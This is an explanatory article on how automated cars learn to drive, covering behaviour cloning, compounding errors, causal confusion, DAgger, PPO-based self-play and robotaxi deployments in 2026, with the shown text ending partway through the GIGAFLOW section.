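# Machine-learned driving and human behaviour in mixed traffic

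## How cars learn to drive, and what it means to drive like a human

An automated car is driven by software and needs no human driver. Thousands now carry passengers in American, Chinese and Gulf cities, where nearly everyone around them still drives by hand, cycles or walks. This is called mixed traffic, and Emuna, Borowsky and Biess (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks*, expected it to last several decades.

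The idea of teaching a car to drive, instead of programming every manoeuvre, is older than the self-driving industry. In 1988 researchers introduced ALVINN, a neural network that turned images of the road into steering commands. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training on examples. PilotNet, a much larger network of the same kind, steered a car on real roads in 2016 after training on recordings of human drivers. Today's systems do far more than follow a lane, and they learn from recordings of human drivers, practice in simulation, or both.

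### From sensors to a planned path

A driving policy is the function that turns what the car observes into its next action or planned path. Its inputs usually include camera images, distance readings from radar or lidar (a laser scanner), the car's own speed and a route instruction such as "turn left". Many policies also use a detailed map. The route instruction matters because the same view of a junction can call for turning or for going straight on, and images alone don't show which.

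Some policies output steering and throttle commands directly. Most now output a trajectory, a series of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds, which a separate controller converts into steering and braking. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that most policies use trajectories because they are much easier to check than steering angles. Engineers can check a planned path for collisions, or for leaving the road, before the car follows it.

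Engineers traditionally built this function from separate parts. Perception software finds vehicles, people and lane lines, prediction software estimates where each road user will go, and planning software picks a path for the controller to follow. Each part has its own target and tests, so an engineer can often trace a fault to one of them. The weakness is in how the parts work together. Perception software can score well on object detection in general and still be poorly suited to planning. Errors in the early parts also spread to all the later ones, a problem that *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) considers especially serious in complex mixed traffic.

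End-to-end learning trains one connected network from sensor input to planned path. When the path is wrong, training can adjust every layer, including those that process the camera images, to improve the final plan. Guan and colleagues point out that many influential end-to-end systems keep identifiable stages, such as a map of occupied space or a list of nearby vehicles, and train them together. The name "end-to-end" can wrongly suggest that the network has no recognisable parts. Joint training makes faults harder to diagnose. It can also produce shortcuts. For example, a network may rely on the car's own current motion and make little use of the camera images.

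### Learning from recordings and learning from reward

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses recorded pairs of what the car observed at a given moment and what the human driver did next. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to the human's. Recordings of ordinary driving are plentiful, so they remain the main source of training. However, small errors move the car into positions where human drivers seldom put it. The recordings contain few examples of how to recover from these positions, so the next error tends to be larger. Emuna and colleagues also mention that a policy which only copies an expert cannot drive better than that expert.

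Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The policy drives, usually in a simulator where crashes do no harm, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. Emuna and colleagues describe an early experiment in a racing simulator, where the policy earned a positive reward for moving forward and lost one point for a collision. Such a reward does not favour driving the way people do. The other cars in the simulator may follow fixed rules or run copies of the same policy, which is known as self-play. Guan and colleagues found reinforcement learning less common than imitation in end-to-end driving and judge it most useful as an addition to imitation, especially for teaching a policy to recover from its own mistakes.

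### Testing a policy

In an open-loop test, researchers give a policy recorded sensor data and measure how far its proposed path lies from the one the human driver took. The policy never moves the car, so the test is cheap and easy to repeat, but it cannot detect drift because each new moment starts from where the human was. Guan and colleagues add that a recorded path is only one driver's choice on one occasion. At a turn across oncoming traffic, a driver might reasonably wait, creep forward or go, but a policy scores worse if it chooses either of the options the recorded driver did not take.

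In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions change what it meets next. If it brakes late, the car is closer to the obstacle a moment later. The test's designers must also decide how the other simulated road users behave. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that rebuilds real traffic scenes in a simulator, describes the trade-off between two methods. Software that controls the other cars lets them react, but their reactions may be unstable or unrealistic. Under log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded paths, so their movements are real but they cannot react. A replayed car will drive straight into a vehicle that was not there during the recording, so log replay cannot show whether another driver would have made room.

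### Robotaxis and driver assistance in late 2026

Two kinds of product use these methods, and people often confuse them. A robotaxi is an automated car that carries paying passengers. A driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a human supervises and stays responsible. The engineering society SAE grades automation from level 0 to level 5. Driver assistance goes up to level 2. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a human must take over on request. Today's robotaxis are level 4, so they need no human driver within a limited area or set of conditions.

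Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the best-known robotaxi service in the United States. In September 2026 it began opening rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company says it provides more than half a million trips a week. Figures from California's regulator show a similar scale, with 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides completed in that state in September alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The service currently uses only surface streets. California barred it from freeways on 11 November after its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

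Tesla's robotaxi service is younger and smaller. In November it opened in Fort Worth, the seventh city where its cars carry passengers with no human monitor on board, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Tesla announced in early September that its fleet had passed one million miles without monitors (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). Amazon's Zoox is at an earlier stage and was still expanding its testing in September (Song, *Battle for the Backseat*, 2026).

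Three Chinese companies operate on a comparable scale. Baidu's Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October, though some were only test sites, and reported about 34 million automated kilometres for the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*. It runs fully driverless services in Shenzhen and Dubai and is testing in London and Hong Kong. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later, according to company figures collected by 刘 (2026) in *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？*. Driverless services still employ people, and Pony.ai counts the pay of remote assistants and ground crews among the running costs of each car.

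Some of these companies also sell driver assistance systems. WeRide sells systems for private cars that it classifies as level 2 and level 3. Pony.ai tried the same but withdrew in 2024, partly because the car models meant to use its system never reached mass production, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). Tesla, General Motors and Ford have long sold driver assistance to private owners. Evidence from the two kinds of product should be considered separately, because when a supervised car avoids a crash, either the software or the person who took the wheel may have prevented it.

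Companies disclose little about how they train these cars. Guan and colleagues excluded purely proprietary systems from their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them. Most public knowledge of the learning methods comes from published experiments, many of them run in simulators, and their results may not hold for a deployed fleet.

### Four things that "human-like" can mean

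For years, researchers have wanted automated cars to fit in with human behaviour, but they haven't settled what that involves. *Human-Like Decision-Making of Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Traffic Scenarios* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023), a review, found no unified theory of human-like driving and some debate over whether automated cars should match human strategies at all. Part of the difficulty is that "human-like driving" covers four different aims.

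The most literal meaning of driving like a human is human-likeness, a statistical resemblance between a policy's driving and recorded human driving. This measure can be narrow, as an experiment by Emuna and colleagues shows. Four people each drove eight rounds of a simulated 4.7-kilometre road, steering around seventeen fixed barricades. Two of them had trouble staying in their lane, so the researchers picked one steadier driver as the expert. They then rewarded a policy for matching that driver's speed and position along the road, including the variation between rounds, and the resulting policy drove like that one person in that one simulator.

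Predictability, meaning that other people can tell what the car is about to do, is a different aim. Emuna's group and Zhang's group both give it as a main reason for making cars drive like humans. Drivers anticipate each other from experience, and they can keep using that experience with a car that behaves as other cars do. The argument is plausible, but the barricade experiment could not test it because there were no other drivers on the road. Human-likeness and predictability also don't always go together. A tram is easy to predict even though it doesn't move as a human driver would, and a person who changes lanes on impulse is hard to predict despite being human.

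People may also mean that the car coordinates well with those around it. Human compatibility is the ability to share the road with people smoothly and without collisions, whether or not the driving resembles theirs. It depends on how the car and the people around it interact, so it can't be judged from the car alone. On a street that parked vehicles have narrowed to one lane, either of two oncoming drivers can go first, as long as both agree on who does. A car that always gave way there would be predictable but might wait a long time to get through.

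Regulators tend to have in mind the conduct of a careful and competent human driver rather than an average one. Zhang and colleagues note that knowledge, experience and emotional disturbance all shape human driving, and that emotional disturbance can make it worse. A faithful copy of human traffic would include tailgating and speeding.

### A lane that ends

A single manoeuvre can pull these aims apart. Suppose that a road narrows from two lanes to one, and that an automated car is in the lane that ends. Traffic in the other lane moves at 30 kilometres an hour with about 12 metres between one car and the next. The automated car is 4.5 metres long. If it moves into the middle of a gap, it leaves less than 4 metres in front and behind, which at that speed is under half a second of travel. Suppose also that local law obliges the merging car to give way. (Some countries tell drivers to take turns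 instead.)

Most drivers at this merge force their way into the short gap and count on the driver behind to brake. To drive like a human, a car would have to force the gap about as often as people do and wait the rest of the time. A crude imitation model can fail at this, because training it to find a single best match to the recordings may average the different choices drivers made. The average of merging and waiting would leave the car straddling the lane line.

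Under this law, a careful and competent driver slows down and waits for a gap that opens without anyone having to brake. In traffic this dense, that may take some time, and the car stops where the lane ends.

The driver behind it has just seen one car after another push in. She expects this one to do the same and is already looking over her shoulder for a gap of her own. The stop surprises her, and she brakes late or runs into the back of a car that has broken no rule. Pushing in is therefore the more predictable choice. If the car is going to wait, it should at least slow down visibly, well before the end of the lane.

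To coordinate, the car must respond to the driver in the through lane at the back of the gap. If he eases off, the car should take the space promptly, because hesitating wastes the opening and leaves him unsure what the car will do. If he closes the gap, the car should drop back, even where a typical driver would press on. Under the compatible policy, the car edges forward with its indicator on and commits only when his response is clear. Its path may differ from both the typical driver's and that of a driver who waits.

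The choice of test can also affect the result. If an open-loop test compares the car with a driver who forced their way into a gap, waiting counts as an error. Under log replay, forcing its way in may count as a collision, because the replayed car behind does not brake. A developer could report either result accurately without showing whether the car merges well among human drivers.

People disagree about what role human behaviour should play in building such a car. Some would train the car to copy recorded human driving. Others would train it by trial and reward in simulation, with little or no human data. A compromise is to train a policy by reward while pulling it towards an anchor policy, which researchers have fitted to human data and then frozen. Others want people to set out in written rules and stated values how the car should behave, instead of leaving it to infer this from what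 drivers happen to do. Some would also judge the finished car against human drivers, however its makers trained it.

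## The case for copying human drivers

Highway codes don't cover much of what drivers do. When two cars reach a narrow junction together, one driver lets the car roll forward slightly, the other stays put, and both know who goes first. How far to roll and how small a gap counts as an offer differ from city to city. People who follow these customs well often can't put them into words, so engineers can't write them all down. The main argument for training a car to copy people is that recordings of their driving contain these customs anyway.

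Copying human drivers also has practical advantages. "Explicitly modeling each possible scenario is unrealistic," wrote Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Software built around a fixed list of obstacles can't respond to one that isn't on the list. Fleets of human-driven cars, however, can record scenarios in bulk. With imitation, engineers also don't have to design a reward, which takes many attempts according to Yildirim and Fallah (2023) in *Human-Like Autonomous Driving on Dense Traffic*, or let an untrained policy learn by crashing.

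Results from Codevilla and colleagues supported this. In a simulator, their cloned policy reached its destination on 90% of drives among traffic in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather. Three rival methods, which relied on extra labels or on trial and error, did so on 62% to 64% of drives.

Tesla is the best-known company to rely on recordings of human drivers. Lambert (2026) explains in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Tesla trains its Full Self-Driving software on data from customers' cars. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the British company Wayve have also built driving models from recordings.

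### From ALVINN to models that use language

ALVINN, the 1988 network, was shallow by today's standards and followed the road using a camera and a laser range finder. Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA built PilotNet, a much deeper network. They trained it partly on off-centre views from extra cameras, paired with steering that would bring the car back to the centre.

In *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), Waymo's researchers instead kept separate perception software, which drew a simplified picture of the scene from above, with lanes, traffic lights, the intended route and a box for each road user. A neural network learned to turn this picture into a path. It was trained on 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving.

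Newer planners differ mainly in how they produce the path. DiffusionDrive, published in 2025, starts from rough candidate paths and refines them over a few steps. Vision-language-action models take in images and text and output driving actions, and some also write out their reasoning. Developers hope that general knowledge from text and images will help these models handle scenes that rarely appear in driving recordings.

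One such scene is a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash. Waymo uses a vision-language model for situations like this, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The company found such models too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space, so the model only passes hints to a faster system.

### Behaviour cloning step by step

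Behaviour cloning starts with recorded pairs of observation and human action, to which engineers add the route command. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, cut Waymo's recordings into 30-second clips. Each training example was five seconds of history and the eleven seconds that followed. They slid this window forward 1.5 seconds at a time to get several overlapping examples from each clip.

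The network then assigns a probability to each action the driver might have taken. In the Waymo study, an action is a small movement chosen from a fixed set, much as a language model chooses its next word from a vocabulary. (SMART, a model of simulated traffic, works in the same way.)

Training compares these probabilities with what the driver actually did. The usual measure is the negative log-likelihood:

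L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | oᵢ, cᵢ; θ)

Here oᵢ is the observation in example i, cᵢ is the route command, aᵢ is the human's action, and θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers. If the network gave the human's action a probability of 0.9, that example adds 0.11 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so the loss is much larger when the network treats something a driver did as nearly impossible. Training changes θ a little at a time to reduce the total loss.

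The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the path's loss is the sum of the steps' losses. During training, the network predicts each step from the human's true previous steps, but on the road it must continue from its own previous steps, including any mistakes.

### Passing left or right

Suppose a van has stopped in the middle of a wide street. Half the recorded drivers passed 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and half 1.5 metres to the right. A simple network outputs one position, and training minimises the squared distance between that position and the driver's.

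If the network always predicts "left", it is right half the time and 3 metres off the other half, for an average squared error of 4.5. If it always predicts the middle, it is always 1.5 metres off, for an average of 2.25. Training therefore favours driving into the van. Absolute distance, which Codevilla and colleagues used, is only slightly better. Every position between the two paths then has the same average error, so training penalises driving into the van no more than going around it.

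The problem lies in the shape of the output. Minimising squared error amounts to minimising the negative log-likelihood when the network can only express a single bell curve of fixed width. A multimodal output can have several peaks. Yildirim and Fallah used a mixture density network, which adds up several bell curves with different weights:

p(a | o) = Σₖ αₖ φₖ(a | o)

Each φₖ is one bell curve and αₖ is its weight. For the van, two curves with weights of 0.5 can cover the left and right paths and leave almost no probability in between. A network that chooses among discrete movements can do the same without bell curves. The version of DiffusionDrive in Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), *Driving with A Thousand Faces*, proposes twenty paths, each with a confidence score, and follows the highest-scoring one.

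Yildirim and Fallah compared the two kinds of output on drone recordings of German motorways. The plain cloned policy averaged 11.43 collisions and the mixture version 10.57, a small improvement. The researchers think the collisions happened mainly because the replayed traffic could not react to the new car.

A policy with several good options also needs a way to settle on one. If it drew a new option every tenth of a second, the car might start to the left and then swerve right. The planner built by Baniodeh and colleagues draws 128 paths from the network and picks the one closest to the others on average, with a bonus for progress along the route. Because it selects a path instead of blending them, the car always follows one that the network proposed.

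### What more data buys

If recordings of human driving contain the skill of driving, training on more of them should produce better machine drivers. Baniodeh and colleagues tested this on 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers, the employees who sit at the wheel during testing. They trained 84 networks of different sizes to predict the paths of eight road users at once.

The loss fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power for training, roughly following a power law in which each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by about the same proportion. With ten times the computing power, the best network would be about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best networks were around 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, which makes them easier to run in a car.

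The curve did begin to flatten. It fitted better when the researchers added a constant, a level below which the loss would not fall however much computing they used. That minimum may partly reflect real unpredictability in what people do. The researchers also suspect more ordinary causes, including overlapping examples and the limited information that the perception software passed on.

Better prediction does not guarantee better driving, so the researchers also ran a closed-loop test. They briefly retrained the networks to follow a route and put them in 30-second simulated scenes, where some road users repeated recorded paths and others reacted. Networks trained with more compute failed in fewer scenes. Earlier studies had often found that better open-loop prediction did not lead to better closed-loop driving, but they compared models of different designs, while this study mainly varied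 scale.

A scene counted as a failure if the car collided, went much further along the route than the human had, or went much less far. The last two conditions measure similarity to the human driver, but the failure total combines them with collisions. The result is therefore good evidence that scale improves copying, but weaker evidence about safety. The researchers also say they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a power law for closed-loop driving.

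Waymo's cars also record the other road users around them. When the researchers trained networks only on those road users and tested them on the Waymo car's path, ten observed miles were as useful as two to three miles of demonstration. This could make data much cheaper, although Waymo's vehicles collected every observation in the study.

Codevilla and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra data often made performance worse. They trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving, and in most conditions 10 hours worked best. All the data came from one small town and one programmed driver, so the later hours mostly repeated the earlier ones. How varied the data were probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Even Waymo's recordings consist mostly of uneventful driving, such as going straight, and emergencies are scarce in any recording of ordinary traffic.

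### Small errors that compound

The training loss measures mistakes in situations that the human driver got into, but on the road the car meets situations that its own driving produces. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how much this difference can matter, starting from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier.

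Suppose a drive lasts T steps and a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong. A mistake at the first step then spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2. This is never more than T²ε, which is Ross and Bagnell's bound. If the car recovered immediately after each mistake, the expected number would be only Tε.

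With an error rate of 0.0001 per step, a drive of 100 steps (ten seconds at ten decisions a second) has 0.01 expected mistakes if errors simply add, while the quadratic bound is 1. Over 1,000 steps, the additive figure rises to 0.1 and the quadratic bound to 100. An open-loop test would show the same error rate in both cases.

The quadratic figure is a worst case that some problems reach, but ordinary lane-keeping need not. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss depends on how much a single mistake adds if a competent driver takes over straight afterwards. If it adds at most u, the extra loss over the whole drive is at most uTε, where ε is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. A competent driver can easily correct a drift of 20 centimetres from the middle of the lane, so u is small in that case, but even an excellent driver may be unable to prevent a crash if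 the car has just pulled out in front of a lorry.

Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer a kart in a racing game, using laps driven by a person. Training on more laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track. The laps were all alike and contained little about how to recover near the edge.

Bansal and colleagues at Waymo also found that, even with 30 million examples, pure imitation could leave the car stuck behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street, or make it hit the vehicle, when there was room to edge past. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) describes the same weakness in a vehicle that failed to avoid obstacles because its training data contained too few such situations.

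### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A second weakness can appear even when the car has not drifted. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network whose input shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can reach a low loss on the recordings by braking when the light is on. When it drives by itself, nobody brakes first, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

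This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the driver's action instead of what caused it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains the example in more formal terms: the hazard on the road causes both the braking and the dashboard light. If the dashboard is covered, the network can't rely on the light and has to find the hazard.

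Extra information can make a policy perform worse. De Haan and colleagues showed this in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous move in a corner of the screen. The policy became better at predicting recorded moves but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that did not. When it drove in the game, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the results varied widely between runs.

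A car's own past motion is an especially easy shortcut for a network to learn, since drivers usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a network that stops at a stop sign only if the car has already begun to slow down. In the recordings, the human driver had always begun to brake. When the network drives, nothing starts the braking, so the car goes through the stop sign.

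Codevilla and colleagues found the opposite failure, a car that stops and won't start again. A car waiting at a red light stays still at almost every recorded moment, so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The researchers counted drives that failed after the car had sat for at least eight seconds without trying to move, and found that these failures became more common with more training data. The recordings came from a program that knew the exact position of everything in the simulator, obeyed the rules and did not crash, so bad driving in the recordings can't explain the result.

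They reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image. This encouraged the network to detect visual cues such as free space ahead and the state of the traffic light. Success rates rose, but some cars still sat at the light.

### Repairs

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first train a policy on an expert's recordings. They then let the policy drive, collect the situations it gets into and ask the expert for the right action in each. They add the answers to the original data, retrain on everything and repeat. In the racing game, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, each with about one lap of new data.

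DAgger deals with drift by showing the policy how to recover from its own mistakes. It also helps with causal confusion, because the misleading pattern breaks down once the policy is driving. But collecting the expert's answers means letting a half-trained car get into trouble, and de Haan and colleagues point out that putting a human driver into dangerous situations may not be possible. They instead train one network to work with many different subsets of its inputs, then use a few expert answers or trial runs to find the subset with which it drives well. In their tests this took far fewer expert answers than DAgger, but most of those tests were games and simple control tasks.

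Bansal and colleagues created the mistakes in software. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees and drew a smooth path back to where the human had ended up. They gave these examples a tenth of the normal weight so that the network would not learn to drift off course. In half of the examples they also hid the car's past motion, so the network had to use the stop sign instead.

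Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. The researchers added penalties for these outcomes to the training loss, along with terms that encouraged progress. The final policy drove a real car on routes with stop signs, traffic lights and turns. The training was no longer pure copying, because engineers had decided what to penalise. Bansal and colleagues also thought that merging and other highly interactive manoeuvres might still need reinforcement learning.

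Closed-loop fine-tuning takes a policy that has learned from recordings and trains it further in a simulator where other road users react. This training corrects the policy according to what happens in situations its own driving produces, so it addresses drift directly. The result depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

Waymo says it uses closed-loop simulation, reinforcement learning and an automated "critic" that looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. A separate system in the car checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject it. The company gives no figures for how much each part contributes, so the performance of its driverless service doesn't show how well imitation would work alone.

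Published planners still have trouble. In tests by Dong and colleagues, DiffusionDrive could not reliably finish simulated routes about a kilometre long. The researchers gave it more closely spaced waypoints and added a rule that braked whenever the vehicle ahead was less than 6 metres or 1.5 seconds away. DiffusionDrive had learned from a public simulator dataset, so these failures may not carry over to companies with far more data. But the failures suggest that newer designs alone have not removed the old problem.

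### Which human?

Most end-to-end systems fit one model to all the drivers in the data and so learn an average style, as Dong and colleagues note. The meaning of "average" depends on how the model produces its output. A network that produces a single output blends the drivers' behaviour. A multimodal policy that picks at random might drive like a cautious person at one junction and an impatient one at the next. If it always picks the most likely action, it follows the most common habit, even when that habit breaks the law.

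Developers also choose which drivers to record. Waymo's scaling study used demonstrations from trained safety drivers, while Tesla uses its customers' driving. Emuna and colleagues were the most selective and copied the steadiest of their four volunteers.

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether an end-to-end planner can learn a more specific style. For Person2Drive, Dong and colleagues had 30 people drive in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The drivers were aged 19 to 27 and had an average of 2.5 years' experience. Each drove two routes eight times and two more routes twice, for a total of 33 hours across all drivers. The researchers described each person's style with ten measurements, such as braking, smoothness and following distance, and compared them using a similarity score that reaches 1 when two sets of measurements match exactly.

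Repeat drives by the same person scored 0.93 on average, and drives by different people scored 0.65, which suggests that individual styles exist. But drives by the same person on different routes scored only 0.60 to 0.73. By this measure, changing the road altered someone's driving about as much as changing the driver did. A planner that copies a person's style on one road may have learned little about how that person drives elsewhere.

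The researchers next adjusted the final part of DiffusionDrive to match each driver. Average similarity to the target driver rose from 0.665 to 0.684. A driver's own repeat drives score 0.93, so this closed only about 7% of the gap. The planner's general driving score improved much more, from 58 to 73 out of 100. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the extra waypoints and the braking rule suppressed some individual style, so a more capable planner might show a larger effect.

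Hao, Jing and colleagues, in *StyleDrive*, used nearly 30,000 scenes of real driving from Singapore and the United States. They classed each scene as aggressive, normal or conservative by combining two labels, one from rules about speed, acceleration and distance to other road users, and one from a vision-language model given the video. A scene counted as aggressive if either label was aggressive, but as conservative only if both were conservative, and people checked doubtful cases. About 80% of the scenes were classed as normal. Because each label describes the driving in a single scene, the benchmark tests broad styles rather than the habits of particular people.

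They then trained four planners with and without the label as an extra input. They scored the planners on safety, progress and comfort, with some thresholds adjusted to the labelled style. With the label, DiffusionDrive's score rose from 79.3 to 84.1, and two other planners gained two to three points. The fourth, a simple network with no input about its surroundings, fell from 63.7 to 60.0.

Matching the style seems to explain little of DiffusionDrive's gain. It still scored 83.0 when the researchers set the label to "aggressive" in every scene, and 83.9 when they set it to "conservative" throughout. The correct label therefore added about a point at most, and most of the improvement must have come from something else in the modified training or network. The planners with labels also stayed closer to the human's path, but the labels contained information about that path because they came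 partly from the motion the planners had to predict. The other vehicles only replayed their recorded movements, so the benchmark could not test how people respond to an aggressive or a conservative car.

A passenger may well prefer a car that drives the way they do. Neither benchmark tested whether people outside the car would find it easier to deal with.

### Can driver assistance grow into full automation?

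The companies that learn from customers' cars hope to improve a driver assistance system until it no longer needs supervision. Waymo calls this a "false summit". It argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, and that a supervising human may handle unusual situations without realising it. Lambert reads this as an attack on Tesla, though Waymo's post does not name the company.

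Waymo also objects to systems in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because engineers can't easily find out how the network reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't reload and try again (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

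Recordings of drivers taking over from driver assistance systems offer a good reply to the argument about supervision. Each one contains a situation that the policy got into and what a person did about it. This is close to what DAgger needs, and a large customer fleet can supply it from far more roads than a company's own test drivers could cover. But a careful supervisor often steps in early, so the recording doesn't show whether the policy would have recovered, and a fault that the supervisor misses may go unrecorded.

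Waymo and Tesla disagree less about imitation than the argument suggests. The models in Waymo's own scaling study learned entirely from cars with a human at the wheel, and the company says it is replacing many small models with a few large ones so that the system can learn from data what matters. Waymo differs from Tesla in its use of lidar and radar as well as cameras, its independent check on every path, and how much weight it gives to driverless experience. It also competes with Tesla and has a commercial interest in the debate.

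Tesla's robotaxis are the most direct test so far. They run with no monitor on board, which shows that a company that started from driver assistance can reach driverless operation on some scale. By the time they had driven their first million miles this way, Waymo had driven more than 200 million. A million miles is enough to expose common faults, but far too few to measure how often the cars would cause a fatal crash.

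## The case for learning by trial and reward

A policy that only copies recordings of human drivers is unlikely to drive better than they do. The recordings also contain so few recoveries from mistakes that the policy's small errors can compound. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, bases its case for reinforcement learning on these limits.

A car learning by trial and reward in simulation has to recover when it drifts towards the kerb, and it can practise this thousands of times without hurting anyone. It also doesn't have to copy human habits. If changing lanes earlier than most people do earns more reward, training will favour it. Programs have already surpassed the best human players of chess and Go by playing against copies of themselves, and the same method can train a driving policy without any recordings of human driving.

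### Reward and return

Engineers write a reward function, which produces a number after every step of driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used a simple one: 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

Training maximises the discounted return, which adds up all future rewards but gives later ones less weight:

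G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after that, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99 and five steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 61% of its value. Braking early may reduce comfort slightly now, but it raises the return because it avoids a large penalty a few seconds later.

### What PPO does at each update

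The usual training method is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which dates from 2017. It trains two networks together. The policy chooses actions, and a second network, the critic, estimates the return the car can expect from its current situation. Each update has five steps:

1. The current policy drives in many simulated worlds at once. It picks actions at random according to its own probabilities, so it sometimes tries unlikely ones. The program stores each observation, action and reward.
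2. The critic estimates the return from every situation the car met.
3. The program calculates each action's advantage, meaning how much better things turned out than the critic had estimated. Suppose the estimate was 2.0, and the car then received a reward of 0.1 and reached a situation worth 2.2. With γ at 0.99, the advantage is 0.1 + 0.99 × 2.2 − 2.0, or about 0.28. (In practice, the calculation blends several steps.)
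4. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but only up to a limit.
5. Training also moves the critic's estimates closer to the returns that the car obtained. After a few passes over the data, the program discards them and the new policy starts driving.

The limit in step 4 comes from the quantity that PPO maximises, averaged over all the stored actions:

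min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

A is the advantage, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action had a probability of 0.10, raising it to 0.12 improves the total, but raising it further adds nothing. The limit is useful because the old policy collected the data, and a large change to the policy in one update would soon lead to situations those data don't cover.

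### GIGAFLOW

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) applied PPO to driving in GIGAFLOW, their simulator at Apple, which ran 38,400 worlds in parallel with up to 150 road users in each. One network of three million parameters controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, and a separate network of the same size served as the critic. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. By comparison, Waymo's scaling study used about 51 years of recorded driving. The researchers estimated a cost of under $5 per million kilometres, which puts the whole run at less than $8,000.

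The simulated world was plain. It had eight maps with 136 kilometres of road between them, which the researchers stretched and flipped into 128 variants. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, so it did not have to find them in camera images. It could not see where they were going. The reward had nine terms:

| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Size |
|---|---|---|
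| Goal | Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 each |
| Collision | Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Off-road | Leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Harsh acceleration or jerk | Up to 0.1 for each limit exceeded |
| Lane | Driving in the right direction, near the lane's centre | Small, varies by driver |
| Velocity | Moving forward along the lane | 0.0025 a second |
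| Reverse | Driving backwards | Up to 0.0075 a second |
| Stop line | Crossing the line at a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Time | Taking longer, except while stationary | 0.000025 a second |

The simulator drew most of these weights at random for each road user. A driver with a collision weight near zero took risks that others avoided, and a few drove against traffic. Since no driver could see another's weights, each had to cope with whatever the others did. The researchers also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5% sometimes could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason.

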